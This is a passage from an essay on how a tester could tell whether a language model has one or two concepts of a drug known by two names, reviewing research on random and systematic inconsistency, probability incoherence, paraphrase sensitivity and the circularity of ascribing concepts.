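Asking a hundred different questions about the drug would help the tester make up for weak evidence if she knew e. Suppose she doesn't, and the answers conflict on 32 of the questions. A model with one concept and an error rate of 0.2 would produce 32 conflicts on average. So would a model that makes no errors and has two concepts with opposed attitudes on 32% of the questions.

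Psychologists who study gambling choices have the same problem. Expected utility theory, a standard account of rational choice, implies that, for certain pairs of choices, anyone who prefers the safer gamble in one will prefer it in the other. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018), in *TEMAP2.R*, give hypothetical results for such a pair. In one table, 65% of people take the riskier gamble in the first choice and 65% take the safer gamble in the second. Everyone's real preferences might fit the theory despite this apparent violation if people make more errors in some situations than in others. In another table, people take the safer gamble equally often in both choices, but the theory might still be false. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca conclude that researchers have to ask each person each question at least twice.

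### Asking again

Random inconsistency is variation between repeated runs of the same question. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) sets out the standard model of it in survey research, which treats an observed answer as a true value plus a random error. Someone who watches three hours of television a day might report two hours on one occasion and four on another, though nothing about their viewing has changed. (Not all variation between repeats is error. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) gives two common explanations of inconsistent choices, one of which is error and the other that a person's real preferences depend on the state they are in.)

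Repeating a question lets the tester estimate e. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) estimates it from how often a person gives different answers to equivalent choices. If the two answers differ in 32% of pairs, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.32 and e = 0.2.

Birnbaum and Bahra illustrate why this matters with two imaginary people, Jane and Joe, who each face two similar choices in each of 20 blocks of trials. In every choice one gamble is plainly better, because it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. Jane picks the worse gamble 13 times out of 40 and Joe picks it 12 times, so Jane looks slightly less rational. But Jane's two choices disagree in nine blocks, which implies an error rate of about 0.34. At that rate, someone who always preferred the better gamble would pick the worse one twice in the same block in about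 two of the 20 blocks, and Jane does so in two. Joe's choices disagree in only four blocks, which implies an error rate of about 0.11. If he always preferred the better gamble, he would hardly ever pick the worse one twice in a block, but he does so in four. Birnbaum and Bahra conclude that Joe sometimes prefers the worse gamble, while Jane's choices give no reason to think that she does. Similarly, a conflict between a model's answers about paracetamol and acetaminophen is stronger evidence of distinct concepts if the model rarely changes its answer when the tester repeats a question.

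The tester can also reduce the effect of errors by repeating each question. Suppose e is 0.2 and she asks about each name 11 times, in a new conversation each time, and takes the majority answer. The majority answer will go against the model's underlying attitude about 1.2% of the time. If the majority answers for the two names conflict, the likelihood ratio in favor of two concepts is about 22, compared with 1.6 for a single pair of conflicting answers.

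This works even if the model makes more errors with one name than with the other. Suppose it has one concept of the drug and believes the drug can damage the liver, but answers wrongly 5% of the time when asked about paracetamol and 30% of the time when asked about acetaminophen. If it is asked about each name once, it is about eight times as likely to say yes for paracetamol and no for acetaminophen as the reverse, which might suggest two concepts. But with enough repetitions, the majority answer will be yes for both names.

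*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors into variance, which differs from run to run, and bias, which stays the same. The researchers collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in a test of scientific reasoning and averaged them in groups. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while the bias did not change. The paper measures bias against the correct answer, whereas the tester cares about departures from the model's own attitude, but in both cases averaging removes only the part of an error that varies.

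### Conflicts that survive repetition

A model's inconsistency is systematic when its answer to each wording is stable but its answers to different wordings conflict. A tester could ask three models about the drug 50 times under each name and count each model's yes answers.

| Imagined model | Yes for paracetamol | Yes for acetaminophen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One concept, random inconsistency | 41 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
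| Two concepts, coherent | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| One concept, systematic inconsistency | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

One pair of answers from the randomly inconsistent model might conflict, but after 50 runs the tester can see that it usually answers yes whichever name she uses. The other two models still look exactly alike after 50 runs, and they would still look alike after 5,000.

A model could end up in the bottom row because a drug's name carries associations besides the drug it stands for. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that language models recommend, found that among answers mentioning the antidepressant sertraline, the brand name Zoloft appeared in 16.5% when the user was a clinician and 35.3% when users were asking about themselves. If models associate names with audiences, the association might also work in the other direction. A model might take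 "acetaminophen" as a sign that it is talking to a worried member of the public, and reply with a reassuring "no" even though it has one concept of the drug and represents the danger correctly.

To add this to the calculation, suppose the tester has averaged away all random error, but a model with one concept would still give stable, conflicting answers to a proportion s of her questions. Suppose too that the same quirk would affect a model with two concepts regardless of its attitudes, so its answers would still conflict half the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5/s. If s is 0.2, the ratio is 2.5, and repeating the same pair of questions can never make a tester who started with even odds more than 71% confident that the model has two concepts.

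The claim that a model has two concepts simply because it always treats the two names differently would be more plausible if the model also failed to connect the names elsewhere. Suppose instead that the model warns a user who mentions having taken acetaminophen not to take paracetamol as well, because they are the same drug. Then it seems more natural to say that the model has one concept and makes a systematic error in answering one question. But the warning doesn't prove this, since a model with two concepts could also give it if it believed that both were concepts of the same drug.

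Models are also systematically inconsistent in cases that a second concept can't plausibly explain. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) reports that reordering what was presented, with no other change, altered some answers from every model it lists, including three run at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next word. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) compares models' answers when asked whether a claim is true with their answers when asked whether it is false. For every model tested, the mismatch was larger than the difference between matched paraphrases. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, suggest that a weaker model's incompatible answers can sometimes come from a single degree of belief that it expresses differently under each framing, though they found little sign of such framing effects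 in the strongest models.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) separates noise from persistent inconsistency in newer models. A model reads some records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine, and estimates the probability of an outcome. In separate calls, it estimates the probability of each possible fault and the probability of the outcome given each fault. By the law of total probability, these estimates should combine to equal the direct estimate. Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to test whether any gap persisted. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, and their gaps varied with wording by similar amounts. But GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging them would remove much of the inconsistency, while Gemini's varied around values other than zero. The persistent part of Gemini's gap was equivalent to about seven percentage points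 for probabilities near 50%. The two models' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the evidence that Gemini's inconsistency persists is stronger than the evidence that it is worse than GLM's.

A tester who runs a model at temperature 0 can also mistake random inconsistency for systematic inconsistency. Suppose a model with one concept gives "yes" a probability of 52% when the question says "paracetamol" and 48% when it says "acetaminophen". At temperature 0, it will always answer yes to the first question and no to the second, barring small computational differences between runs, even though it is almost undecided on both. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found conflicting answers in up to 47% of sets of paraphrases under deterministic decoding, which switches off the random choice of words. Results like these call for caution because the conflicts may not reflect firm attitudes, even though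 random sampling did not cause them.

Rewording a question is a better check of a model's reliability than repeating it. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, found that models usually switched between right and wrong answers more often when a question was reworded without changing its meaning than when it was repeated. A tester who only repeats a question will therefore tend to overestimate how reliable a model is. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, instead put an irrelevant sentence before each question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to a palace. They point out that a model can give the same wrong answer every time a prompt is repeated, and they found that answers that stayed the same when the context changed were more likely to be correct.

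Changing the wording can expose a false positive, where a tester finds a difference that isn't there. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. With the official wording, GPT-3.5's position on the economic scale shifted by 2.125 points between languages. A tester with Pierre in mind might have concluded that the model thought about economic policy differently in different languages. With a paraphrased questionnaire, the shift was −0.031, which is practically zero. Some differences between languages remained after the paraphrase, so not every such shift comes from the questionnaire's wording.

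A tester asking about paracetamol can likewise vary everything in the question except the name. Quirks that depend on the rest of the wording should then tend to average out. But the effect of the name itself will remain, because the name is what she is comparing. To allow for that effect, she would need another method, such as control questions about other pairs of names.

### Real differences that the test misses

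The test can also produce false negatives, in which the model has two concepts but the tester finds no conflict. A coherent model's attitudes under the two concepts may agree on some questions, so the tester has to ask about more than one property of the drug. If the model is inconsistent, she can miss a difference even when she asks the right question. Suppose the model believes under one concept that the drug can damage the liver and under the other that it can't. At e = 0.2, a single pair of answers will match 32% of the time, when exactly one of them is reversed.

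With more noise, the tester needs many more runs. At e = 0.45, this model answers yes 55% of the time for one name and 45% of the time for the other. In 20 runs of each question, she should expect about 11 yeses for the first name and 9 for the second, a difference that could easily be chance. She would need about 200 runs of each for the expected difference to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise points out that researchers can't distinguish a real change in a model's opinions from sampling noise unless its answers are stable when they repeat the questions.

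Training can leave a model inclined to say yes to whatever a user suggests, and this habit can hide a difference between concepts even when the model's answers aren't noisy. If the model says yes when asked whether paracetamol can damage the liver, and yes again for acetaminophen, the tester can't infer whether it has one concept or two, because it would have said yes in either case. *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (2025) uses the example of a friend who looks at a coin and reports how it landed. If the friend may be someone who always says "heads", the coin may have landed tails even though the friend reported "heads".

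Weaker habits cause the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose that the habit determines both answers on 80% of questions, that the model otherwise reports its attitudes perfectly, and that a model with two concepts still has opposed attitudes on half of the questions. A model with two concepts will then give conflicting answers only 10% of the time. A conflict would show that the model has two concepts, since a model with one never gives conflicting answers. But matching answers have a probability of 90% with two concepts and 100% with one, so they provide almost no evidence about which it has.

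The same habit can produce a false positive if the tester changes the form of the question. Suppose she asks whether paracetamol can damage the liver, and then whether acetaminophen is safe for the liver at any dose. A model with one concept and a strong habit of agreeing will answer yes to both, which will look like a conflict between two concepts. She can't rule this out by checking that the answers are stable. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares models with human survey respondents, found that a model called Scout repeated its answers more reliably than people did, but was also more likely to endorse both a personality trait and its opposite.

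## How inconsistent are language models, and in what ways?

The calculations so far used invented error rates. Researchers have measured real ones, which vary enormously between models and between tasks. They have found at least six kinds of inconsistency:

- Between repeats: a model answers the same question differently in different runs.
- Between probabilities: it gives probabilities for related events that cannot all be right.
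- Between word and action: it reports one degree of confidence and acts on another.
- Between definition and use: it defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it.
- Between expressions: its answer changes when the question uses another name, wording or language.
- Between directions: it recalls a fact when asked about one of the things involved, but not when asked about the other.

A second concept is a natural explanation only for conflicts between expressions or between directions, because those are the only cases in which the tester describes one thing in two ways. Whatever causes the other conflicts could also make a model with one concept of a drug give conflicting answers when the drug is called "paracetamol" and when it is called "acetaminophen".

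### Repeating a clear question

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) tested models by asking them the same questions several times. It excluded questions on which a model could reasonably change its answer because the wording was ambiguous or because it was indifferent between the options. Frontier models, the most capable ones available, rarely contradicted themselves. "Model organisms", which researchers train further on narrow material to study some behaviour, often did, taking incompatible stances on subjects such as introspection and AI safety.

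A tester who asks a frontier model a clear yes-or-no question can therefore expect few conflicts from random inconsistency. But suppose she checks the consistency test by training a small model to have two concepts of one drug. The training might also make the model contradict itself for other reasons, and then she couldn't tell which effect her test had detected.

A model can also lack a settled attitude. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a version of twenty questions in which the model secretly picks a target and answers yes or no to a user's guesses. The models had trouble keeping to one target, which shifted during the game. Missing memory is a likelier explanation than cheating, since the target never appears in the text of the conversation and little else holds the model to its first choice. Nothing suggests that the model had two concepts of one target.

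### Probabilities that do not fit together

The probability that a day is rainy or cold must equal the probability that it is rainy plus the probability that it is cold but not rainy. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used several rules like this to test GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. Their questions covered 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics. They combined each model's answers into scores that would always be zero for a coherent model.

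None of the four models was fully coherent, and their errors followed a pattern that psychologists had already found in people. The errors roughly cancelled out when a formula added as many probabilities as it subtracted. When it added more, the score was above zero and increased with the imbalance.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory on which a judge has a coherent set of underlying probabilities but pulls every answer towards 50%. If θ is the underlying probability, then on average:

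> reported probability = [N / (N + 2β)] θ + β / (N + 2β)

Here N is the number of samples the judge draws before answering, and β is the strength of the pull. Suppose N is 8, β is 1, and the model's underlying probabilities are 30% for a rainy day, 20% for a cold day without rain, and 50% for a day that is rainy or cold. Its reported probabilities will be 34%, 26% and 50%. The two parts now add up to 60%, although the whole is still 50%.

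If this theory is right, the model has one coherent view of the weather but reports it in a way that makes it look incoherent. Averaging over repeats would not help, because the pull is the same each time. But the evidence for the theory is limited. Zhu and Griffiths say the models' answers fit about as well with a rival theory, in which noise corrupts the samples. A judge who answered 50% to everything would also produce a similar pattern.

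Bruno de Finetti showed that a set of probabilities is incoherent exactly when someone could make a set of bets against it, called a Dutch book, that guarantees a profit. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of movements in share prices, with each question in its own session. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. A bettor could buy separate bets on the fall and the rise for a total of 0.7833, sell the combined bet for 0.8167, and keep the difference whatever the share price did.

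The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. If one makes a set of probabilities consistent while keeping the largest change to any of them as small as possible, that largest change equals the guaranteed profit. On average, it was about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 for Mistral. Because these two models' rates differ by a factor of about a hundred, a tester can't assume that one model's rate of inconsistency applies to another.

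A tester also can't assume that one model's rate of incoherence stays fixed. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about ten times worse. Relevant additions such as a news headline about the company or instructions on how to make the forecast also raised it, but a table of the share's past movements lowered it. If a tester puts the question about paracetamol in one story and the question about acetaminophen in another, the stories alone might make the answers conflict.

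Some of the inconsistency seems to come from using separate conversations. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), stronger models are mostly coherent within one dialogue, but their probabilities from different conversations often break basic rules, including extensionality, which requires two descriptions of the same event to receive the same probability. This makes it harder to interpret tests that use separate conversations to prevent one answer from influencing another.

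Potash compared direct estimates from seven recent models with estimates built up from possible causes. The table gives the average gap between the two estimates in log-odds. For probabilities near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The persistent gap is what remains after Potash removes the effect of wording. It is averaged in a way that gives more weight to large gaps, so it can be larger than the average gap.

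| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The size of the gap depended heavily on the kind of question. Every model's average gap was close to zero when the prompt stated every number and the task was a straightforward calculation. Gaps were largest when the model had to use verbal reports of varying reliability to judge a claim with several linked parts. On these questions, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. A gap of 0.80 is the difference between 50% and 69%.

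This pattern is better explained by a failed inference than by a second concept. The same names and records appear in every query about an item, and the models pass simple checks, such as giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to one. They go wrong when they have to reason through something that isn't stated in the records, such as whether a source is careful. In every model, larger gaps also went with larger errors against the true probability, as one would expect if the reasoning had failed.

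Incoherence can sometimes help a model, however. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for models to take in new evidence. Some came close to Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far evidence should change a probability, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better performance on the task. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the models' probabilities describe the world badly, so exact reasoning from them gives bad results. A developer who trains a model only for performance may therefore have no reason to remove this kind of incoherence.

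### Betting against a stated belief

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of events on the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's odds and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. No model, under any version of the test, placed more than 79% of its bets on the side its own estimate favoured. Several strong models, including the GPT models, bet against their own estimates more often than not.

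Most of the models could bet sensibly on artificial cases such as a fair coin toss, so their inconsistency didn't come from misunderstanding the task. The bets weren't random either, because the direction of a model's bets stayed much the same when the researchers changed the payoff rule.

A third explanation is that the models revised their estimates when they saw the market's odds, which are evidence about the event. This could account for small bets but not for bets on the wrong side. A model that moved its estimate part of the way towards the market's odds should still bet in its original direction, and a model that moved its estimate all the way has no reason to bet.

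The results look more like systematic inconsistency, or like fragmentation, in which one set of beliefs guides what the model reports and another guides its bets. They don't seem to show that the model has separate concepts of the event for reporting and betting, because the question describes the event in the same words both times. If a change of task were enough to create a second concept, almost any inconsistency would be evidence of one.

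The stated confidence may also never have been the belief that the model acts on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test for this. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of being ill, and then treats some of them. If the patients it treats turn out to be ill more often than the ones it doesn't treat, its decisions reflected information that its stated probability left out. Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs change meaningfully as they deliberate, so a model that reasons at length before it bets may no longer hold the belief it reported.

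### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. By "concept" they mean a set of rules for sorting things, such as the rules for what counts as a haiku, rather than a way of thinking of a thing. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify, write or edit examples. Even for concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of both the writing and the editing tasks, and misclassified more than a quarter of the examples, where guessing would misclassify half.

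Such failures could come from a stable misunderstanding, so Mancoridis and colleagues also measured how often a model's own answers conflict. They asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether what it had written was an example. The incoherence score is twice the proportion of mismatches, so 0 means the answers never conflict and 1 is the score expected from random guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning its answers conflicted 32% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.09, DeepSeek-R1 0.04 and o3-mini 0.03.

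The paper concludes that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. A Fregean could redescribe this as having two concepts for one word, as Peter does for "Paderewski". But neither description is needed for one of the paper's examples, in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. Its explanation and final judgment are consistent, and its only mistake was the word it chose.

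Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers. A person would probably have corrected the line before showing it to anyone, but a model that writes one word after another cannot go back to correct it. This may partly explain why o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer, scored so low, although Gemini 2.0 Flash also did well without doing so.

The incoherence score doesn't carry over to other tasks. In a second experiment, each model started from a question it had answered correctly, wrote new questions on the same topic, answered them, and graded its own answers. The models also wrote and graded slightly wrong answers, to catch any model that approved everything. On a scale where 1 again means guesswork, o3-mini's failure rate was 0.66, worse than GPT-4o's 0.46. Measuring o3-mini's inconsistency by whether it recognised its own examples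 would have badly underestimated how often it disagreed with itself here.

The paper's argument about exams is close to the argument about counting concepts. Passing a good exam shows that a student understands the subject, but only because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways and examiners choose questions that detect those misunderstandings. If models misunderstand in other ways, they can pass without understanding. Similarly, conflicting answers from a person are good evidence of two concepts because we can usually rule out that she is contradicting herself on a simple question, but models may go wrong in ways we have not learned to rule out.

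A later study of ten frontier models and 491 concepts, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), found that models still differ substantially in whether they apply a concept the same way when they write and when they evaluate. The more consistent models were also more likely to make mistakes from a set that physicians had validated, even after adjusting for benchmark scores. A stable misconception would have this effect, since a model that always applies the same wrong rule gives consistent but wrong answers.

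### Inconsistency that comes from the scoring

Some of what researchers report as inconsistency may come from how they extract an answer. They can ask a model to state its confidence, run it many times and count its answers, or read off the probability it assigns to a next word or letter. The last method is convenient but can mislead. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) lists several known problems: the most probable first word may not match the answer the model would go on to write, the probability may be split among different ways of writing the same answer, and models favour some answer labels regardless of the question.

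A tester who compares only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of a model's answer can record a conflict even when the full answers agree. For example, a model might begin with "Yes" when asked whether paracetamol can damage the liver. Asked the same question about acetaminophen, it might begin with "No need to worry at normal doses" and then add that an overdose can destroy the liver.

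How consistent a model appears can depend heavily on how its confidence is measured. Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they changed them. A sensible model should stick more often to the answers it is more confident about, and they scored this from −1 to +1. On short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored +0.64 when they measured its confidence by repeated sampling. When they used the probabilities of its words instead, it scored −0.89, as if it gave up its most confident answers most readily. Mistral Small showed a similar reversal on difficult science questions. Each model's behaviour under challenge was the same for both measures.

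A measure of confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are right. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that widely used measures can look well calibrated and still systematically violate the conditions for coherent belief. A tester who finds a conflict should therefore read the full answers before blaming the model's concepts or its reasoning.

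### Different words for the same thing

In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase questions or translate them from English into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish, then compared its answers to the original and new versions. Because the model wrote the new versions itself, it ought to treat them as equivalent to the originals. The researchers also asked the English questions twice in identical words to see how often its answers differed even when the wording stayed the same.

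When a model was asked who won a given medal in Olympic downhill skiing, its answers matched 88.9% of the time if the question was repeated word for word, but only 61.5% of the time if it was paraphrased. For example, the model named Brigitte Oertli as the women's bronze medallist of 1988 when given the original question, but Karin Dedler when given the paraphrase. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the English and German answers matched only 51.2% of the time.

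The scoring method explains little of this inconsistency. The researchers accepted "Berlino" as a match for "Berlin". They also checked whether the model did poorly at arithmetic in Swedish because it wrote out the whole equation instead of just the sum, but allowing for this raised its accuracy by only 2%.

Ohmer and colleagues conclude that the model's understanding depends on the form of the question. For the skiing questions, though, missing knowledge seems a better explanation than two concepts. The model answered fewer than 38% of them correctly in any version, so for most questions it probably had no firm belief about who won, and a change of wording could change its answer from one plausible name to another.

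If the model had been guessing among many equally likely names, it would have contradicted itself far more often when the wording stayed the same. But the experiment used a temperature of 0.2, which exaggerates mild preferences by raising the probability of each option to the fifth power and rescaling. If the model leans towards one of two names by only 65% to 35%, it will choose that name about 96% of the time at this setting, and two runs will agree about 92% of the time. So the high agreement rules out guessing among many names, but not a weak preference that a new wording could reverse.

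Even if a model's answers to a question and its paraphrase or translation firmly conflicted, we could not tell which concept had split. To infer two concepts, we need a pair of sentences that differ in one expression, and a paraphrase or translation changes the whole question. The model might think differently of the event, the medal or the year, or it might be thinking the same thought twice. Ohmer and colleagues acknowledge that they use Frege's term loosely and that two expressions can share a sense, as a sentence and its close paraphrase often do.

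Their discussion of matching answers is more useful for counting concepts. A model could learn the right answer separately in each language, so shared correct answers are weak evidence of a shared concept. Shared mistakes are better evidence, because a model that says in both English and German that the capital of Morocco is Marrakesh, when it is Rabat, probably drew both answers from a common source.

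*Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant et al., 2024) comes much closer to the paracetamol example. It swaps brand names for generic names, and the reverse, in questions from two medical exams. Only the name changes, so any difference in a model's answers must have something to do with the name. Accuracy fell by 1% to 10%.

The fall in accuracy can understate the rate of conflict, because swapping the name may turn some wrong answers right as well as some right answers wrong, and these changes cancel out. Memorisation is also a good alternative to the two-concept explanation. The researchers found exam questions in widely used training data and suggest this as a possible cause. A model that has memorised a question with "Tylenol" in it may be unable to retrieve the answer when the name changes, and then has to work it out afresh. The resulting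 fall in accuracy would not be evidence about the model's concept of the drug.

### Facts that models recall in one direction

Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 and Llama-1 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models then could not answer who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The effect also appeared with real people. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but often could not name Tom Cruise as her son. Across the celebrities tested, it named the parent correctly 79% of the time when given the child, but named the child correctly only 33% of the time when given the parent.

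"Tom Cruise" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" refer to the same man, but a model that can name Cruise's mother and can't say who Pfeiffer's son is need not have two concepts of him. It fails to affirm under one description what it affirms under another, which is a weaker conflict than denying it, and a missing memory is enough to explain that failure. Models can usually reverse such a fact when it is in the prompt, so they don't lack the inference. They seem to store the fact in a form they can retrieve from "Tom Cruise" but not from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

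A tester could make the same mistake with drugs. If a model's training text discusses liver damage mostly under the name "paracetamol", the model might answer that it knows of no danger from acetaminophen, only because that name doesn't trigger recall of the fact. The tester would learn more by stating in the question that an overdose of paracetamol is dangerous, without saying that the two names refer to the same drug. If the model then warns her about acetaminophen too, it can connect the names, and its first answer was probably a failure of recall.

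### Where inconsistency has fallen

More capable models are generally more coherent about probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths found smaller errors in the larger model of each family. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that, across five families, larger and more capable models respond to evidence more consistently with Bayes' theorem. Those models had been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants. Among the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the more coherent ones were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. In Potash's results, the average gap was about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

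Longer reasoning does not seem to explain why some models are more consistent than others. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) per answer and DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900, yet DeepSeek had a much larger persistent gap. Its gap was exceptionally uneven, with almost exactly coherent answers on most items and consistently wrong ones on a few. A model like that could pass a short consistency check and still fail on the question the tester cares about.

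Consistency is less closely tied to capability when a model has to act on what it says. Pal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy did not reliably predict whether it would bet in line with its beliefs, and that better-calibrated models sometimes did worse. When the researchers challenged models' answers, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88 for how sensibly it chose which ones to defend, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. All of these models are at least a generation old, so current ones may do better.

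Conflicts between expressions matter most for counting concepts, but we have the least evidence about how capability affects them. Ohmer, Gallifant and Berglund and their colleagues all tested models from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 paraphrase results described earlier suggest that wording still matters, but a paraphrase changes far more of a question than swapping one name for another does. Repeating Gallifant and colleagues' design on a current model, with questions too new to be in its training data, would separate the effect of a drug's name from the effect of having memorised the exam questions.

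## Why does telling concepts apart depend on ascribing beliefs, and the reverse?

Before researchers can measure how often a model contradicts itself, they have to decide which of its answers are about the same thing. Ohmer and colleagues counted a mismatch between the answers to a question and its paraphrase as an inconsistency because they took the two to mean the same thing. Someone who thought the model understood the question and its paraphrase differently would not count the mismatch as an inconsistency.

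A consistency test depends on the same kind of decision, and it leads the tester round in a circle.

1. To know whether a model contradicts itself, she has to know the contents of its attitudes. A "yes" and a "no" contradict each other only if the model affirms and denies one thought.
2. To know the contents, she has to know which concepts the model used. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a standard view on which concepts are the parts of a proposition, as the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge is part of the proposition that the Golden Gate Bridge is large.
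3. To know which concepts the model used, she applies Evans's criterion, which separates them by what a rational agent could believe.
4. To apply the criterion to the model, she has to know whether the model is rational, which depends partly on whether it contradicts itself.

Suppose the tester concludes that a model has two concepts of paracetamol because it is rational and gave conflicting answers. Asked why she thinks it is rational, she may say its beliefs are consistent, because it believes under one concept that the drug can damage the liver and under the other that it can't. But she can describe its beliefs that way only if it has two concepts, which is what she was trying to show. A tester who concludes that the model has one concept and is irrational can also argue in a circle.

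### Four answers about one drug

The circle leaves an interpreter a lot of freedom. Suppose a tester asks whether the drug can damage the liver, using each name twice, once without context and once after the user has mentioned a headache.

| Prompt | Name | Context | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | paracetamol | bare question | yes |
| 2 | acetaminophen | bare question | no |
| 3 | paracetamol | headache | no |
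| 4 | acetaminophen | headache | yes |

One interpreter gives the model four concepts of the drug, one for each prompt. On this interpretation, the model believes that the drug can damage the liver under the first and fourth concepts, and that it can't under the second and third. Each belief uses a different concept, so the model is perfectly coherent and reported every belief correctly.

A second interpreter ascribes to the model one concept and the belief that the drug can damage the liver, and treats answers 2 and 3 as errors. A third instead ascribes the belief that the drug is harmless, and treats answers 1 and 4 as errors. Both interpretations also fit the data.

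The first interpreter's method works on any finite set of answers to such questions. For each prompt i, the interpreter posits a concept cᵢ that the model uses only in that prompt. If the model answered yes, the interpreter ascribes to it the belief that cᵢ is F, and if it answered no, the belief that cᵢ is not F. These beliefs don't contradict each other, because a contradiction would require the model to affirm and deny the same thought, and each of these thoughts uses a different concept of the drug. If the tester repeats a prompt and gets a different answer, the interpreter can use a new concept for each run.

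The model can't rule this out by saying that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug. If that answer contained c₁ and c₂, the model's beliefs would imply that one drug both can and can't damage the liver. But the interpreter can say that the answer contained two further concepts, c₅ and c₆. On this interpretation, no concept ever appears in more than one answer, so none of the model's beliefs has any bearing on the others. But we normally credit someone with a concept of a drug partly because she can use what she has learned about it to answer a new question.

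There are 15 ways to divide the four answers among concepts. If each concept comes with one belief about the liver, we can find the minimum number of errors each division requires.

| Number of concepts | Ways to divide the answers | Fewest errors required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 in one case, 1 in four, 2 in two |
| 3 | 6 | 0 in two cases, 1 in four |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

Two concepts are enough to make the model perfectly coherent, provided that it uses one for prompts 1 and 4 and the other for prompts 2 and 3. This pairing is odd because it follows neither the name nor the context. With a more natural pairing, the model has either one concept for each name, or one for bare questions and another for questions about headaches. In both cases each concept gets one yes and one no, so the interpreter has to allow two errors, as many as with a single concept.

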